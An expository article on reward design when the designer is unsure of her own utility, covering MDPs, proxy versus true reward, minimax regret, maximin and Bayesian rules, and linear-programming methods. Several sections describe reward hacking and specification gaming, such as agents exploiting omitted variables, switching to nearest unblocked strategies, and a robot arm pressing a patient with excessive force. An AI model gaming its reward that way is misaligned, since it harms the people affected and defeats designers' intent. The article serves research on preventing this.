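# Minimax-regret and robust reward design when the designer is uncertain of their own utility

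## The problem: writing a reward when you are unsure what you value

Reward design means writing down a numerical objective for an artificial agent to maximise. It belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores, though economists study a similar problem when they ask what contract an employer should offer. Much of this work assumes that the designer knows what she wants and only has to express it. A smaller body of work considers a designer who has several candidate utilities, any of which might be her own, and must choose a reward anyway. She can minimise her largest possible loss across the candidates, which is the minimax-regret approach, or she can assign the candidates probabilities and weigh them accordingly, as Bayesian methods do.

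### The order of moves

The designer first fixes a reward, and the agent then adopts whatever behaviour scores highest under it. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to something and a follower responds. The paper gives the example of a teacher who sets a grading policy. If the whole grade rests on the final exam, students may skip the homework and cram the night before. Without changing what she wants from them, the teacher can give students a reason to study regularly by also counting homework and attendance.

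The usual model of the agent's side is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. A policy is a rule giving the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

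A delivery robot with γ = 0.5 starts at a depot. It can reach the customer's door in one step by cutting across a flower bed, or in two by following a footpath. Once at the door, it stays there. The designer writes a reward of 1 for every step at the door and 0 for everything else. Cutting across then earns 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, and the footpath earns 0.5.

We can also compute the same totals using a policy's occupancy measure, μ, which is a table of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.

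| State and action | μ, cutting across | μ, footpath | Reward as written | What she values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, cut across | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Depot, take footpath | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Footpath, keep going | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Door, stay | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Multiply each count by its reward, add up, and the value comes out:

value = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

This is a product of two lists of numbers, so value is linear in the occupancy measure μ. It is not linear in the policy's probabilities, as Wu and colleagues note, which is why much of the mathematics of reward design uses μ. Dividing each count by the total for its state recovers the policy, except in states the agent never reaches, where μ does not determine it. The counts in each column above sum to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Some authors multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution.

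A best response is a policy that scores highest under the reward the agent is given. For the reward as written, the best response is cutting across the bed. There can be more than one best response. If the designer adds a penalty of exactly 0.5 for crossing the bed, both routes score 0.5 and the agent may take either. With a penalty of 0.49 it cuts across, and with 0.51 it walks round. Wu and colleagues emphasize this sudden switch because a small misjudgement in the reward can cause a large change in what the designer gets.

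### What she writes and what she values

The last column of the table holds the designer's true utility, which is what she values, whether or not she can state it. The column before it holds the proxy reward, the function she wrote and the agent maximises. Under her true utility, the cut across the bed is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the footpath 0.5, so the agent's best response leaves her 1.5 worse off than the footpath would. The flower bed is an omission, something she values that the proxy reward does not include.

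*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, defines the reward design problem in the standard way, as finding the reward R that maximises the expectation of F(A(R)). Here A is the procedure that trains a policy under R, and F is the designer's evaluation of that policy. R matters only through the behaviour it produces, so designers often depart from their true utility on purpose. For example, a robot that earns a point only for finishing a task may never earn it, so designers add smaller rewards for getting closer. With a perfect maximiser, a designer who knew her true utility could use it as the reward.

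Designers can build the proxy without writing a formula. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of today's large language models build it from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or programs that check answers.

### Why the designer is unsure

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons why people struggle to specify rewards. First, people find it extremely hard to turn preferences into exact quantities. Most of us would want the robot to spare the flowers, but few could say how many seconds of delay that is worth. Second, even a small problem can require many rewards. One of the paper's test problems has two servers, three levels of demand on each, and three units of computing resource to share out, which makes 90 states and 10 actions, and hence 900 rewards.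 Third, people confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, since a state can look good merely because it leads to good states.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement-learning experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could in a simple gridworld. Fifty-three percent of them wrote a reward function whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to treat reward as a grade for each state and action on its own, whereas the algorithm adds the grades up over time.

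The paper's test world shows how this goes wrong. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. If "hungry but not thirsty" scores at least as high as both of the fed states, the optimal policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. A designer could easily score it that high, because quenching thirst is progress toward eating. A reward with 900 numbers would probably be no easier to get right. The experts in the study had been told the goal, so the study measures how hard it is to write a reward for a known objective. A designer who is unsure of the objective faces that difficulty as well as her own uncertainty.

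Designers sometimes leave things out of a reward because they never thought of them. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She thinks only of grass and dirt when she writes the reward, but the robot then meets lava. Alice has a view about lava, but penalising it or ignoring it would have produced the same behaviour in every situation she considered, so nothing prompted her to choose between the two. Other omissions are deliberate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender system whose designers care about community well-being but leave it out because they cannot measure it.

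Having a language model write the reward helps with some of this, and model-written rewards often beat hand-written ones on benchmarks. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that policies with high scores can still behave badly. Two of its authors watched what the trained policies did. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot arm trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The naturalness ratings are subjective and come from only two people, but the force on the arm is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on their judgment.

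### Why a strong optimiser makes omissions costly

Russell (2014) gives the general reason in *Of myths and moonshine*: when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser will often push the remaining ones to extreme values. The delivery robot's reward leaves out the flowers, so the robot will sacrifice them, like anything else the reward omits, whenever doing so increases the reward even slightly.

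*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, questions the "often" in that claim. It argues that the claim is not obviously true when the optimised variables only have to reach ordinary, plausible values, but becomes likely when the agent drives them to values that would not otherwise occur. So the danger grows with how hard the agent optimises.

Adding a penalty for each bad behaviour as it comes to light can still leave an agent other extreme ways to maximise its utility. The essay *Edge instantiation*, named after the tendency of maximisers to land on extreme solutions, gives the example of an agent that has to fill a cauldron. Its utility rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workplace. If its designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. If she instead gives it a utility of 1 for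 a cauldron holding at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, extra water earns nothing, but the agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building more machines to keep refilling the cauldron.

A companion essay, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, describes a pattern in which an agent penalised for taking one route switches to the most similar route that escapes the penalty. The essay lists three conditions under which to expect this: the agent is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the world is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring routes, and the agent lacks a complete criterion of what the designer values. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent to it.

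These are thought experiments, and the one direct test among recent papers had the opposite result. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained only on a proxy reward found two ways of gaming it without any prompting. The experimenters then added a cost aimed at those two exploits, and the final policy stopped gaming and recovered much of the true performance. Patching succeeded here, but the test resembles the noughts-and-crosses case because the experimenters had built the gap between proxy and true reward themselves, in a world small enough to inspect.

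Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a proxy and badly on the true utility, are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They worry about more capable agents. A robot running an untrained neural network falls over and does no harm, whereas rearranging the world in pursuit of the wrong objective takes competence. Researchers call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this does not determine whether the policy the agent ends up with is good or bad. For example, if the designer's true penalty for crossing the flower bed were 0.3, the cut would be worth 0.7 to her and the footpath 0.5, so leaving the flowers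 out of the reward would not have hurt her.

### The uncertainty set

Suppose she remembers the flower bed but cannot say exactly how much she minds the robot crossing it. Let c be the utility she loses if it does. She is confident that c lies between 0 and 2. Each value of c gives one utility function, and together these functions form her uncertainty set, the utilities she treats as possibly her own. She should want the robot to cut across if c is below 0.5 and to take the footpath if c is above 0.5, so she cannot tell from this range which route she should want.

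Regan and Boutilier mention several sources for such a set. The designer may state bounds, as here. She may also answer questions. If she says that the penalty c for crossing the bed is at least 1, that rules out the lower half of the range. Or someone may observe her behavior. If she takes the footpath when she could have cut across the bed, and she acts on her true utility, c must be at least 0.5.

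A newer method starts from an existing proxy reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, measured over the states and actions of a reference policy already known to behave acceptably. The lower this correlation, the more the rewards in the set can disagree with the proxy. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards for states and actions the reference policy never reaches, so the set includes rewards that are arbitrarily low there.

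So far the doubt has been about which utility in the designer's set is the true one, but the true utility may also lie outside the set. Suppose workers have just relaid the footpath in wet cement, and walking on it carries a penalty of 4. The designer never thought of this, so every utility in her set gives the footpath a penalty of zero. If she is cautious about large values of c, she will send the robot along the footpath, for a true value of 0.5 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5. Even at c = 2, the flower bed would have given −1, so her caution about the flowers made the outcome worse.

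The guarantees in this literature are therefore conditional. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much their method improves on the reference policy, assuming the true reward lies in the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use probabilities instead, and their method cannot do well unless its prior over utilities gives weight to something reasonably close to the true one. A set defined by correlation has the advantage that it can cover omissions nobody listed, but its worst-case reward is unbounded below in states the reference policy has not visited.

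### Choosing a policy or choosing a reward

Given an uncertainty set, Regan and Boutilier's designer chooses a policy. This suits a designer who can compute the policy and install it in the robot directly. In Wu and colleagues' setting, she only provides a reward and the agent works out how to act, so she has to choose among rewards based on the best responses they induce.

The two problems can have different answers. Suppose she decides that the best hedge against her doubt about c is for the robot to toss a coin between the flower bed and the footpath. She can easily write this policy directly. But under a reward, the coin toss is optimal only if both routes score exactly the same, and then always cutting across the flower bed is also optimal. If she controls only the reward, she can't guarantee that the robot will hedge.

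Either way, the designer hedges only against the doubts she knows she has. Does hedging also make the agent less likely to exploit what she left out?

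## Three ways to choose under uncertainty about utility

To hedge, the designer needs a rule for choosing among actions given her candidate utilities. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a new customer's door by crossing the lawn, by taking a gravel path that cuts across the edge of the grass, or by following the road. The lawn is the quickest route and the road is the slowest. The designer thinks her true utility depends either on speed alone or on both speed and the condition of the lawn.

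| Route | Value if only speed matters | Value if the lawn matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 10 | 0 |
| Gravel path | 6 | 6 |
| Road | 4 | 8 |

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decisions that the available data cannot settle. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. None of the routes here is dominated, since each beats each of the others under one of the two utilities. To choose among undominated options, theorists have mostly used three rules: expected value, maximin and minimax regret.

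### The rules and their origins

Let U be the uncertainty set and V(π, u) the value of policy π under utility u. If the designer can give each utility a probability p(u), she can pick the policy with the highest expected value:

max over π of Σ p(u) · V(π, u)

Because value is linear in the occupancy measure, the designer gets the same answer by averaging the candidate rewards with weights p(u) and maximising the average.

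Maximin needs no probabilities. She finds the lowest value each policy could have and picks the policy for which this is highest:

max over π of min over u in U of V(π, u)

Minimax regret needs no probabilities either, but it compares each policy with the best she could have done. The regret of π under u is

R(π, u) = max over π′ of V(π′, u) − V(π, u)

and she picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

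min over π of max over u in U of R(π, u)

Maximin and minimax regret come from statistics. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) traces them to Abraham Wald, who in 1950 considered a minimax solution generally reasonable when a statistician has no prior probabilities. Wald minimised the largest negative income, which is equivalent to maximin. The regret version is usually named after Leonard Savage, who published *The Theory of Statistical Decision* in 1951. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy.

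Savage, a reluctant founder of minimax regret, credits Wald with most of the idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (second edition, 1972; first edition, 1954). Wald had regarded problems in which the best available income is zero in every case as typical, and the two rules coincide in those problems. Savage also disliked the word "regret", which he found emotionally charged, and called the quantity "loss". By the second edition, he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

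### Applying the rules to the robot

Let p be the probability that only speed matters. The lawn then has expected value 10p, the path 6, and the road 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p. The road is best when p is below 0.5, the path when p is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the lawn when p is above 0.6.

Under maximin, the designer compares the lowest number in each row, which is 0 for the lawn, 6 for the path and 4 for the road. She picks the path.

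To find the regret, she subtracts each value from the best value in its column, which is 10 if only speed matters and 8 if the lawn matters too.

| Route | Regret if only speed matters | Regret if the lawn matters too | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gravel path | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Road | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Minimax regret also selects the path, with a largest regret of 4, although it is not the best route under either utility. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, point out that this can happen in general, so a search limited to policies that are optimal for some candidate can miss the minimax-regret policy.

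The designer can do better still if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it crosses the lawn with probability q and otherwise takes the path. Its expected regret is 4(1 − q) if only speed matters and 2 + 6q if the lawn matters too. Both equal 3.2 at q = 0.2, so the minimax-regret policy is to take the path 80% of the time and the lawn 20%.

Randomising does not help with the other two rules. Maximin still selects the path, because any mixture that includes the lawn or the road is worth less than 6 under one of the utilities. A mixture's expected value is an average of the expected values of its options, so, as Savage notes, it cannot exceed the largest of them. But Zhang and colleagues show that minimising maximum regret sometimes requires randomising, even when every action has a predictable result.

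The 3.2 is an average over the robot's random draws. If the lawn matters and the draw sends the robot across it, the designer loses 8 on that delivery. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to, for example, the people running a hospital. A designer who can only write a reward cannot make sure that the robot randomises, so the figure of 4 is often more relevant.

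### The least favourable prior

The figure 3.2 also turns up in a calculation that uses probabilities. If only speed matters with probability p, the expected regrets are:

- lawn: 8(1 − p)
- path: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- road: 6p

A Bayesian picks the route with the smallest expected regret. This is also the route with the highest expected value, because the value of the best route under each utility does not depend on her choice. As p increases, her expected regret rises along the road's line to 3 at p = 0.5, then along the path's line to 3.2 at p = 0.6, and then falls along the lawn's line. The prior at p = 0.6 is called the least favourable prior because her expected regret is highest there, even though she chooses the best route.

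A policy's expected regret is an average of its regrets under the two utilities, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. At p = 0.6 every route, and so every mixture of routes, has an expected regret of at least 3.2. No policy can therefore have a largest regret below 3.2, and the 80/20 mixture is optimal because it reaches that bound. Savage uses a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928, which implies that some prior always gives a bound the best policy can reach, provided there are finitely many options and cases and the chooser may randomise. At p = 0.6 the lawn and the path each have an expected regret of 3.2 and the road has 3.6, so adding the road to the mixture would raise its largest regret above 3.2.

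*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), a paper on training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, likewise concludes that, in its setting, the policy that minimises the largest regret is also optimal under the worst-case prior. So someone who minimises maximum regret makes a choice that some Bayesian could make too. But that Bayesian would be indifferent between the lawn, the path and every mixture of the two, so the prior alone would not lead her to 80/20. More importantly, the 0.6 is calculated from the table of values and need not be anyone's actual belief.

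That can lead to silly choices. Savage's 1954 example is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Someone following minimax regret would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, though almost anyone at the time would have bet against obsolescence. A designer who is nearly sure that she cares about the lawn would object to our robot for a similar reason.

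Still, Savage thought the rule could be acceptable when the smallest attainable maximum regret is small compared with the losses other serious options might bring. He imagines a critic pointing out that his own probabilities favour a different act. He might answer that he does not know his own mind well enough to rely on those probabilities, but is certain of the limit on his loss. This answer suits a designer who is unsure what she values rather well. In the robot example, however, her largest regret falls only modestly, from 6 for the road to 3.2 or 4.

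### Why count only avoidable loss

As Regan and Boutilier put it, a maximum regret of δ guarantees that no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever utility in the set is true. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues for minimax regret on the grounds that maximum regret measures how much worse a decision may be because the chooser does not know the true state. Maximin does not separate that loss from bad outcomes that no choice could have prevented.

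Suppose the designer adds a third candidate utility, under which the parcel is already late and every route is worth −5. Every route now has a lowest value of −5, so maximin no longer distinguishes between them. Regret under the new utility is zero for every route, so the regret rule still selects the path. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* prefers regret for this reason, since an adversary trying to lower an agent's score can pick scenarios in which nothing the agent does makes a difference.

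Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms do not always imply this weakness. The axioms still single out maximin when the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. But when the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, as with the "yesterday" utility, a chooser can ignore the bad states without violating the axioms.

Maximin can also make evidence useless. Savage describes a person who suspects that his ladder is defective. Buying a new one has a payoff of −1 either way. Using the old one has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin he should replace it, and tests do not change this. Suppose he has a free test that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the ladder is defective, his expected payoff from trusting the test is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. This is slightly worse than −1, so under maximin he should ignore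 the test. Under minimax regret he should trust it, because his regret is then at most 0.09, compared with 2 if he replaces a sound ladder. A designer who can learn about her own values by answering questions needs a rule under which her answers can change her choice.

### Options nobody chooses

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that the choice can depend on options the chooser would never take. Suppose the robot could also stop on its way to reseed the lawn, which would make the delivery hours late. The designer values this at −20 if only speed matters and 14 if the lawn matters too. The best value under the second utility rises from 8 to 14, so the regret of every original route under that utility rises by 6.

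| Route | Regret if only speed matters | Regret if the lawn matters too | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Gravel path | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Road | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reseed on the way | 30 | 0 | 30 |

She now picks the road rather than the path, even though she does not intend to let the robot reseed anything. Randomising does not prevent this, because her choice also changes from the 80/20 mixture to the road.

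Adding an option worth 30 if only speed matters and −100 if the lawn matters too would instead make crossing the lawn her minimax-regret choice among unrandomised options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that, in general, any option that is best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding another option. The paper also proves that any rule based on regrets has this problem unless it reduces to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

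Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option the designer would not choose should not change her choice among the rest. Savage compares violating it to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken.

He replies that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. It is a rule of thumb for people who cannot say what is best, and anyone who ranked all options consistently and respected dominance-like principles would in effect already have probabilities. He adds that the switch looks less odd in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after hearing that goose is available. An unsure designer is in a similar position. Before reseeding was possible, her regret from choosing the path was only 2 if the lawn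 mattered. Now it is 8, and the road is a better compromise.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* cites another reply, Amartya Sen's 1993 argument that following an axiom of this kind is not in itself a sound basis for judging a decision rule. The paper adds that violating the principle never leads to a dominated choice. For example, neither the path nor the road is dominated, with or without reseeding.

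These replies answer the charge of irrationality, but the practical problem remains. A robot's options are all the policies it can carry out, so an upgrade can change which of the old policies the designer should install, and an extreme policy she would never allow can still set the benchmark for measuring the regret of the others. Her regret bound may also fail to hold after the upgrade. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another. It aims instead to learn stakeholders' utilities, so that they can guide organ allocation as policies change.

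### What each rule gives up

*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single preference ranking can represent the choices of someone who minimises regret. A theorist therefore has to specify what that person would choose from each menu of options. Maximin avoids this complication because adding or removing options never changes how it ranks two others.

But maximin breaks a different axiom, usually called independence. Under this axiom, your ranking should not change if you replace each option with a lottery between it and some fixed outcome, at the same odds for every option. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a colleague takes over the delivery, with a result worth 0 if only speed matters and 20 if the lawn matters too. The lawn becomes (5, 10), the path (3, 13) and the road (2, 14). Maximin now selects the lawn instead of the path, although the colleague's delivery does not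 depend on the designer's choice. The regret rule still selects the path, because every regret halves.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) sets out the axioms for all three rules. Expected utility satisfies independence, and its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Maximin's ranking doesn't depend on the menu either, but it satisfies only a weakened form of independence. Minimax regret satisfies independence as long as every option on the menu is mixed with the same lottery, but its ranking can change with the menu.

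Jörg Stoye's characterisation of regret includes an axiom called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this axiom, a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it is strictly better than all of them in at least one case, as reseeding is when the lawn matters. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that regret therefore avoids the decoy effect, in which adding a plainly inferior option changes people's choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps Stoye's axiom and adds two more to characterise a version of minimax regret for someone whose plans must stay consistent as data arrive.

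*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that four axioms, together with some regularity conditions, imply that the choice depends only on the best and worst outcome of each option. Minimax regret violates the first axiom. A designer who found all four compelling would have to reject minimax regret, but she would also have to ignore every outcome between the best and the worst.

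### A common scale for different utilities

In the problems Savage studied, one utility function applied across all possible states of the world, so a loss of 4 meant the same thing in each. Even when he reinterpreted the rule for groups such as juries, he assumed that the members shared a utility function and differed only in their probabilities. The unsure designer has several candidate utility functions, and she cannot tell from the functions alone how a unit of one compares with a unit of another.

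Her behaviour would not reveal it either. As Grand-Clément notes, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Suppose we multiply the lawn utility by ten. If the designer were sure it was hers, she would want the same things as before. But the regrets under it are now 80 for the lawn, 20 for the path and 0 for the road, so the largest regrets are 80, 20 and 6 respectively, and she picks the road. If she may randomise, she takes the road about 73% of the time and the path the rest.

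The other two rules also depend on how the utilities are scaled. With the lawn utility multiplied by ten, expected value favours the road until the probability of "only speed" reaches about 0.91, instead of 0.5. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) finds that decisions that average over a distribution of possible utility functions are sensitive to how one represents those functions. Under maximin, dividing the lawn utility by ten moves the choice to the road. Subtracting 20 from all the lawn utility's values does the same, because the lowest value of every route then comes from the lawn utility. That subtraction cancels out of regrets and comparisons of expected value. Minimax regret therefore requires the utilities to share a common unit but, unlike maximin, not a common zero.

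Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone unsure between moral theories should act. One proposal, the zero-one rule, gives each theory's best option the value 1 and its worst the value 0. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for giving every theory the same variance across options, because this best gives each an equal say. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about earlier joint work, questions this because adding a duplicate of an existing policy changes the variance but not the range. It concludes that the zero-one rule has the best formal properties, but describes equalising the gap between the average policy and the best one as more natural.

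All of these scales depend on the menu. The post notes that no reasonable way of normalising the utilities satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value under the zero-one rule therefore has the same weakness that people criticise in regret. In the robot example, suppose a Bayesian designer uses this rule and thinks the two utilities equally likely. With the original three routes, the path scores 0.54 and the others 0.5, so she chooses the path. Once reseeding is available, the ranges change, the road scores 0.69 and the path 0.65, and she switches to the road.

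She can reduce this dependence by setting the scale once across all the decisions she might face, weighting each by how likely she is to face it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours this approach, partly because setting the scale afresh for each decision can lead her to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* does not use the menu at all. It represents each stakeholder's utility as a list of weights on different outcomes and requires the squares of the weights in each list to add up to 1. This is a convenient convention, but it does not show that two people's concerns are equally strong.

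A more concrete suggestion, from a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, is to give a dollar the same value under every utility. This goes wrong for a utility that hardly values dollars, so the commenter proposes using a broad basket of resources instead. A robot's designer may be able to use time. If she thinks a minute's delay is equally bad whether or not the lawn matters, she can measure every utility in minutes of delay. The utilities in the flower-bed example already shared a common unit, because they differed only in the penalty for crossing the bed.

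But perhaps she thinks that if the lawn matters, speed matters less, and she cannot say how much less. She could try to capture this doubt by letting the multiplier on the lawn utility range from 1 to 10 in her uncertainty set. Regret scales with the multiplier and is never negative, so it is always largest at 10. Minimax regret would then give the same result as fixing the multiplier at 10, and the robot would take the road.

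## Computing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret

With three routes and two candidate utilities, the designer can find the minimax-regret policy by hand, but realistic problems are much larger. A robot with only ten states and five actions has almost ten million (5¹⁰) policies that never randomise, and the candidate utilities may fill a continuous range. Regan and Boutilier (2009) solve a series of linear programs instead of checking every combination of policy and utility. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves large ones quickly.

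### The linear program

The designer first writes what she knows about the reward as linear inequalities. She might say that crossing the flower bed has a reward between -2 and 0, or that crushing a rose is at least twice as bad as crushing a tulip. The rewards that satisfy all her inequalities form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. The polytope must be bounded, because otherwise her regret could be infinite.

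Occupancy measures let her describe the policies in the same linear way. A table of counts μ belongs to some policy exactly when no count is negative and the counts balance in every state s′:

Σ μ(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

The left sum is over actions, and the right sum is over all states and actions. α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. So the count for a state is its starting probability plus its discounted arrivals. For example, when the robot cuts across the flower bed, the count for the door is 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.

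Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, proves that some policy based only on the current state achieves the minimax regret, because every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy without memory.

Let r · μ be the value of policy μ under reward r, let ν be any competing policy, and let U be the polytope. In this notation, the designer's problem is

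min over μ of max over r in U of max over ν of (r · ν − r · μ)

The innermost maximum gives the regret of μ under r, and the two maxima together give its maximum regret. The problem is like a game in which the designer picks μ and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward and the competing policy that make her loss as large as possible. To turn it into a linear program, she adds a variable δ that serves as a ceiling on her loss:

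minimise δ
subject to r · ν − r · μ ≤ δ for every reward r in U and every policy ν, and the balance equations for μ

Each constraint is linear in μ and δ. There are infinitely many constraints, but most are redundant. For a given reward, only the constraint for its best policy matters, since any other competitor gives a weaker one. For a given pair of policies, the loss is linear in r, so it is largest at a corner of the polytope. One constraint per corner is therefore enough, but there can be far too many corners. If she puts separate upper and lower bounds on each of the 50 rewards in the ten-state problem, the polytope has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a thousand trillion.

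The task is much easier when the designer's uncertainty set is a short list of reward functions. She can solve the MDP once for each reward to find its best value, then solve one linear program with a single constraint per reward.

### Adding constraints as needed

Few of the constraints affect the answer, so Regan and Boutilier add them one at a time, using Benders' decomposition. Each round first solves the master problem, which is the linear program above with only the constraints found so far, to get a policy μ and a value of δ. It then solves a subproblem to find the reward and competing policy that maximise the regret of μ. If this maximum regret equals δ, no missing constraint would change the answer and the procedure stops. Otherwise, that reward and competing policy define a new constraint for the next round.

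To illustrate with the choice between lawn, gravel path and road, suppose the designer's utility may be "only speed matters", "the lawn matters too", or any weighted average of the two. The polytope is a line segment with these two utilities as its corners. She starts with only the constraint that δ cannot be negative, and the software happens to return the policy of crossing the lawn.

| Round | Constraints so far | Policy from the master problem | δ | Its actual maximum regret |
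|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cross the lawn | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Lawn matters, competitor takes the road | Road | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | As above, plus only speed matters, competitor crosses the lawn | 80% path, 20% lawn | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In every round, δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the adversary is limited to some of its options. The current policy's maximum regret is an upper bound. The designer can therefore stop early and know at most how far her policy's maximum regret is from the lowest achievable. In tests on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

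### Why the worst reward is hard to find

The master problem is barely harder to solve than an ordinary MDP, so the subproblem takes most of the time. In the subproblem, the designer's policy μ in r · ν − r · μ is fixed, but r and ν are both unknown and are multiplied together. This makes the problem non-convex, so a search that improves the answer in small steps can stop at a reward that is worse than nearby rewards but not the worst overall.

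Regan and Boutilier remove the product by working with the value V(s) that the competing policy earns from each state s. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and then continuing with that policy, which is r(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This is linear in r and V. Since the program tries to make V as large as possible, V needs an upper limit, and the right limit is the value of the action the competitor actually takes. A switch I(s, a), equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the others, imposes it:

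V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M · (1 − I(s, a))

When the switch is 1, the limit is Q(s, a), and when it is 0, the large constant M makes the limit too loose to matter. Each state-action pair has its own switch, which must be either 0 or 1, so the subproblem is a mixed-integer program. These can take far longer to solve than linear programs.

The designer can save time by allowing the switches to take fractional values. V may then include part of M and be too high, but the reward the program finds is still one of her candidates. She solves the MDP for that reward and uses its true best value in the new constraint. In the 2009 tests, this changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average, and the error in the maximum regret did not grow with the size of the problem. But the procedure may now miss the worst reward. The regret it reports can therefore be too low but never too high, so it does not give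 the designer a guaranteed upper limit.

The problem itself is hard, not just this formulation of it. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, state that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. The theorem in Xu's thesis covers a task that sounds easier, deciding whether the maximum regret of a given policy is at least 1. When n linear inequalities define the polytope, this task is NP-complete with respect to the numbers of states, actions and inequalities. Even checking a proposed policy is therefore hard, since no known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in time bounded by a polynomial in its size. The proof translates the question of whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution made up only of zeros and ones into a question about maximum regret.

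### Why working backwards in time fails

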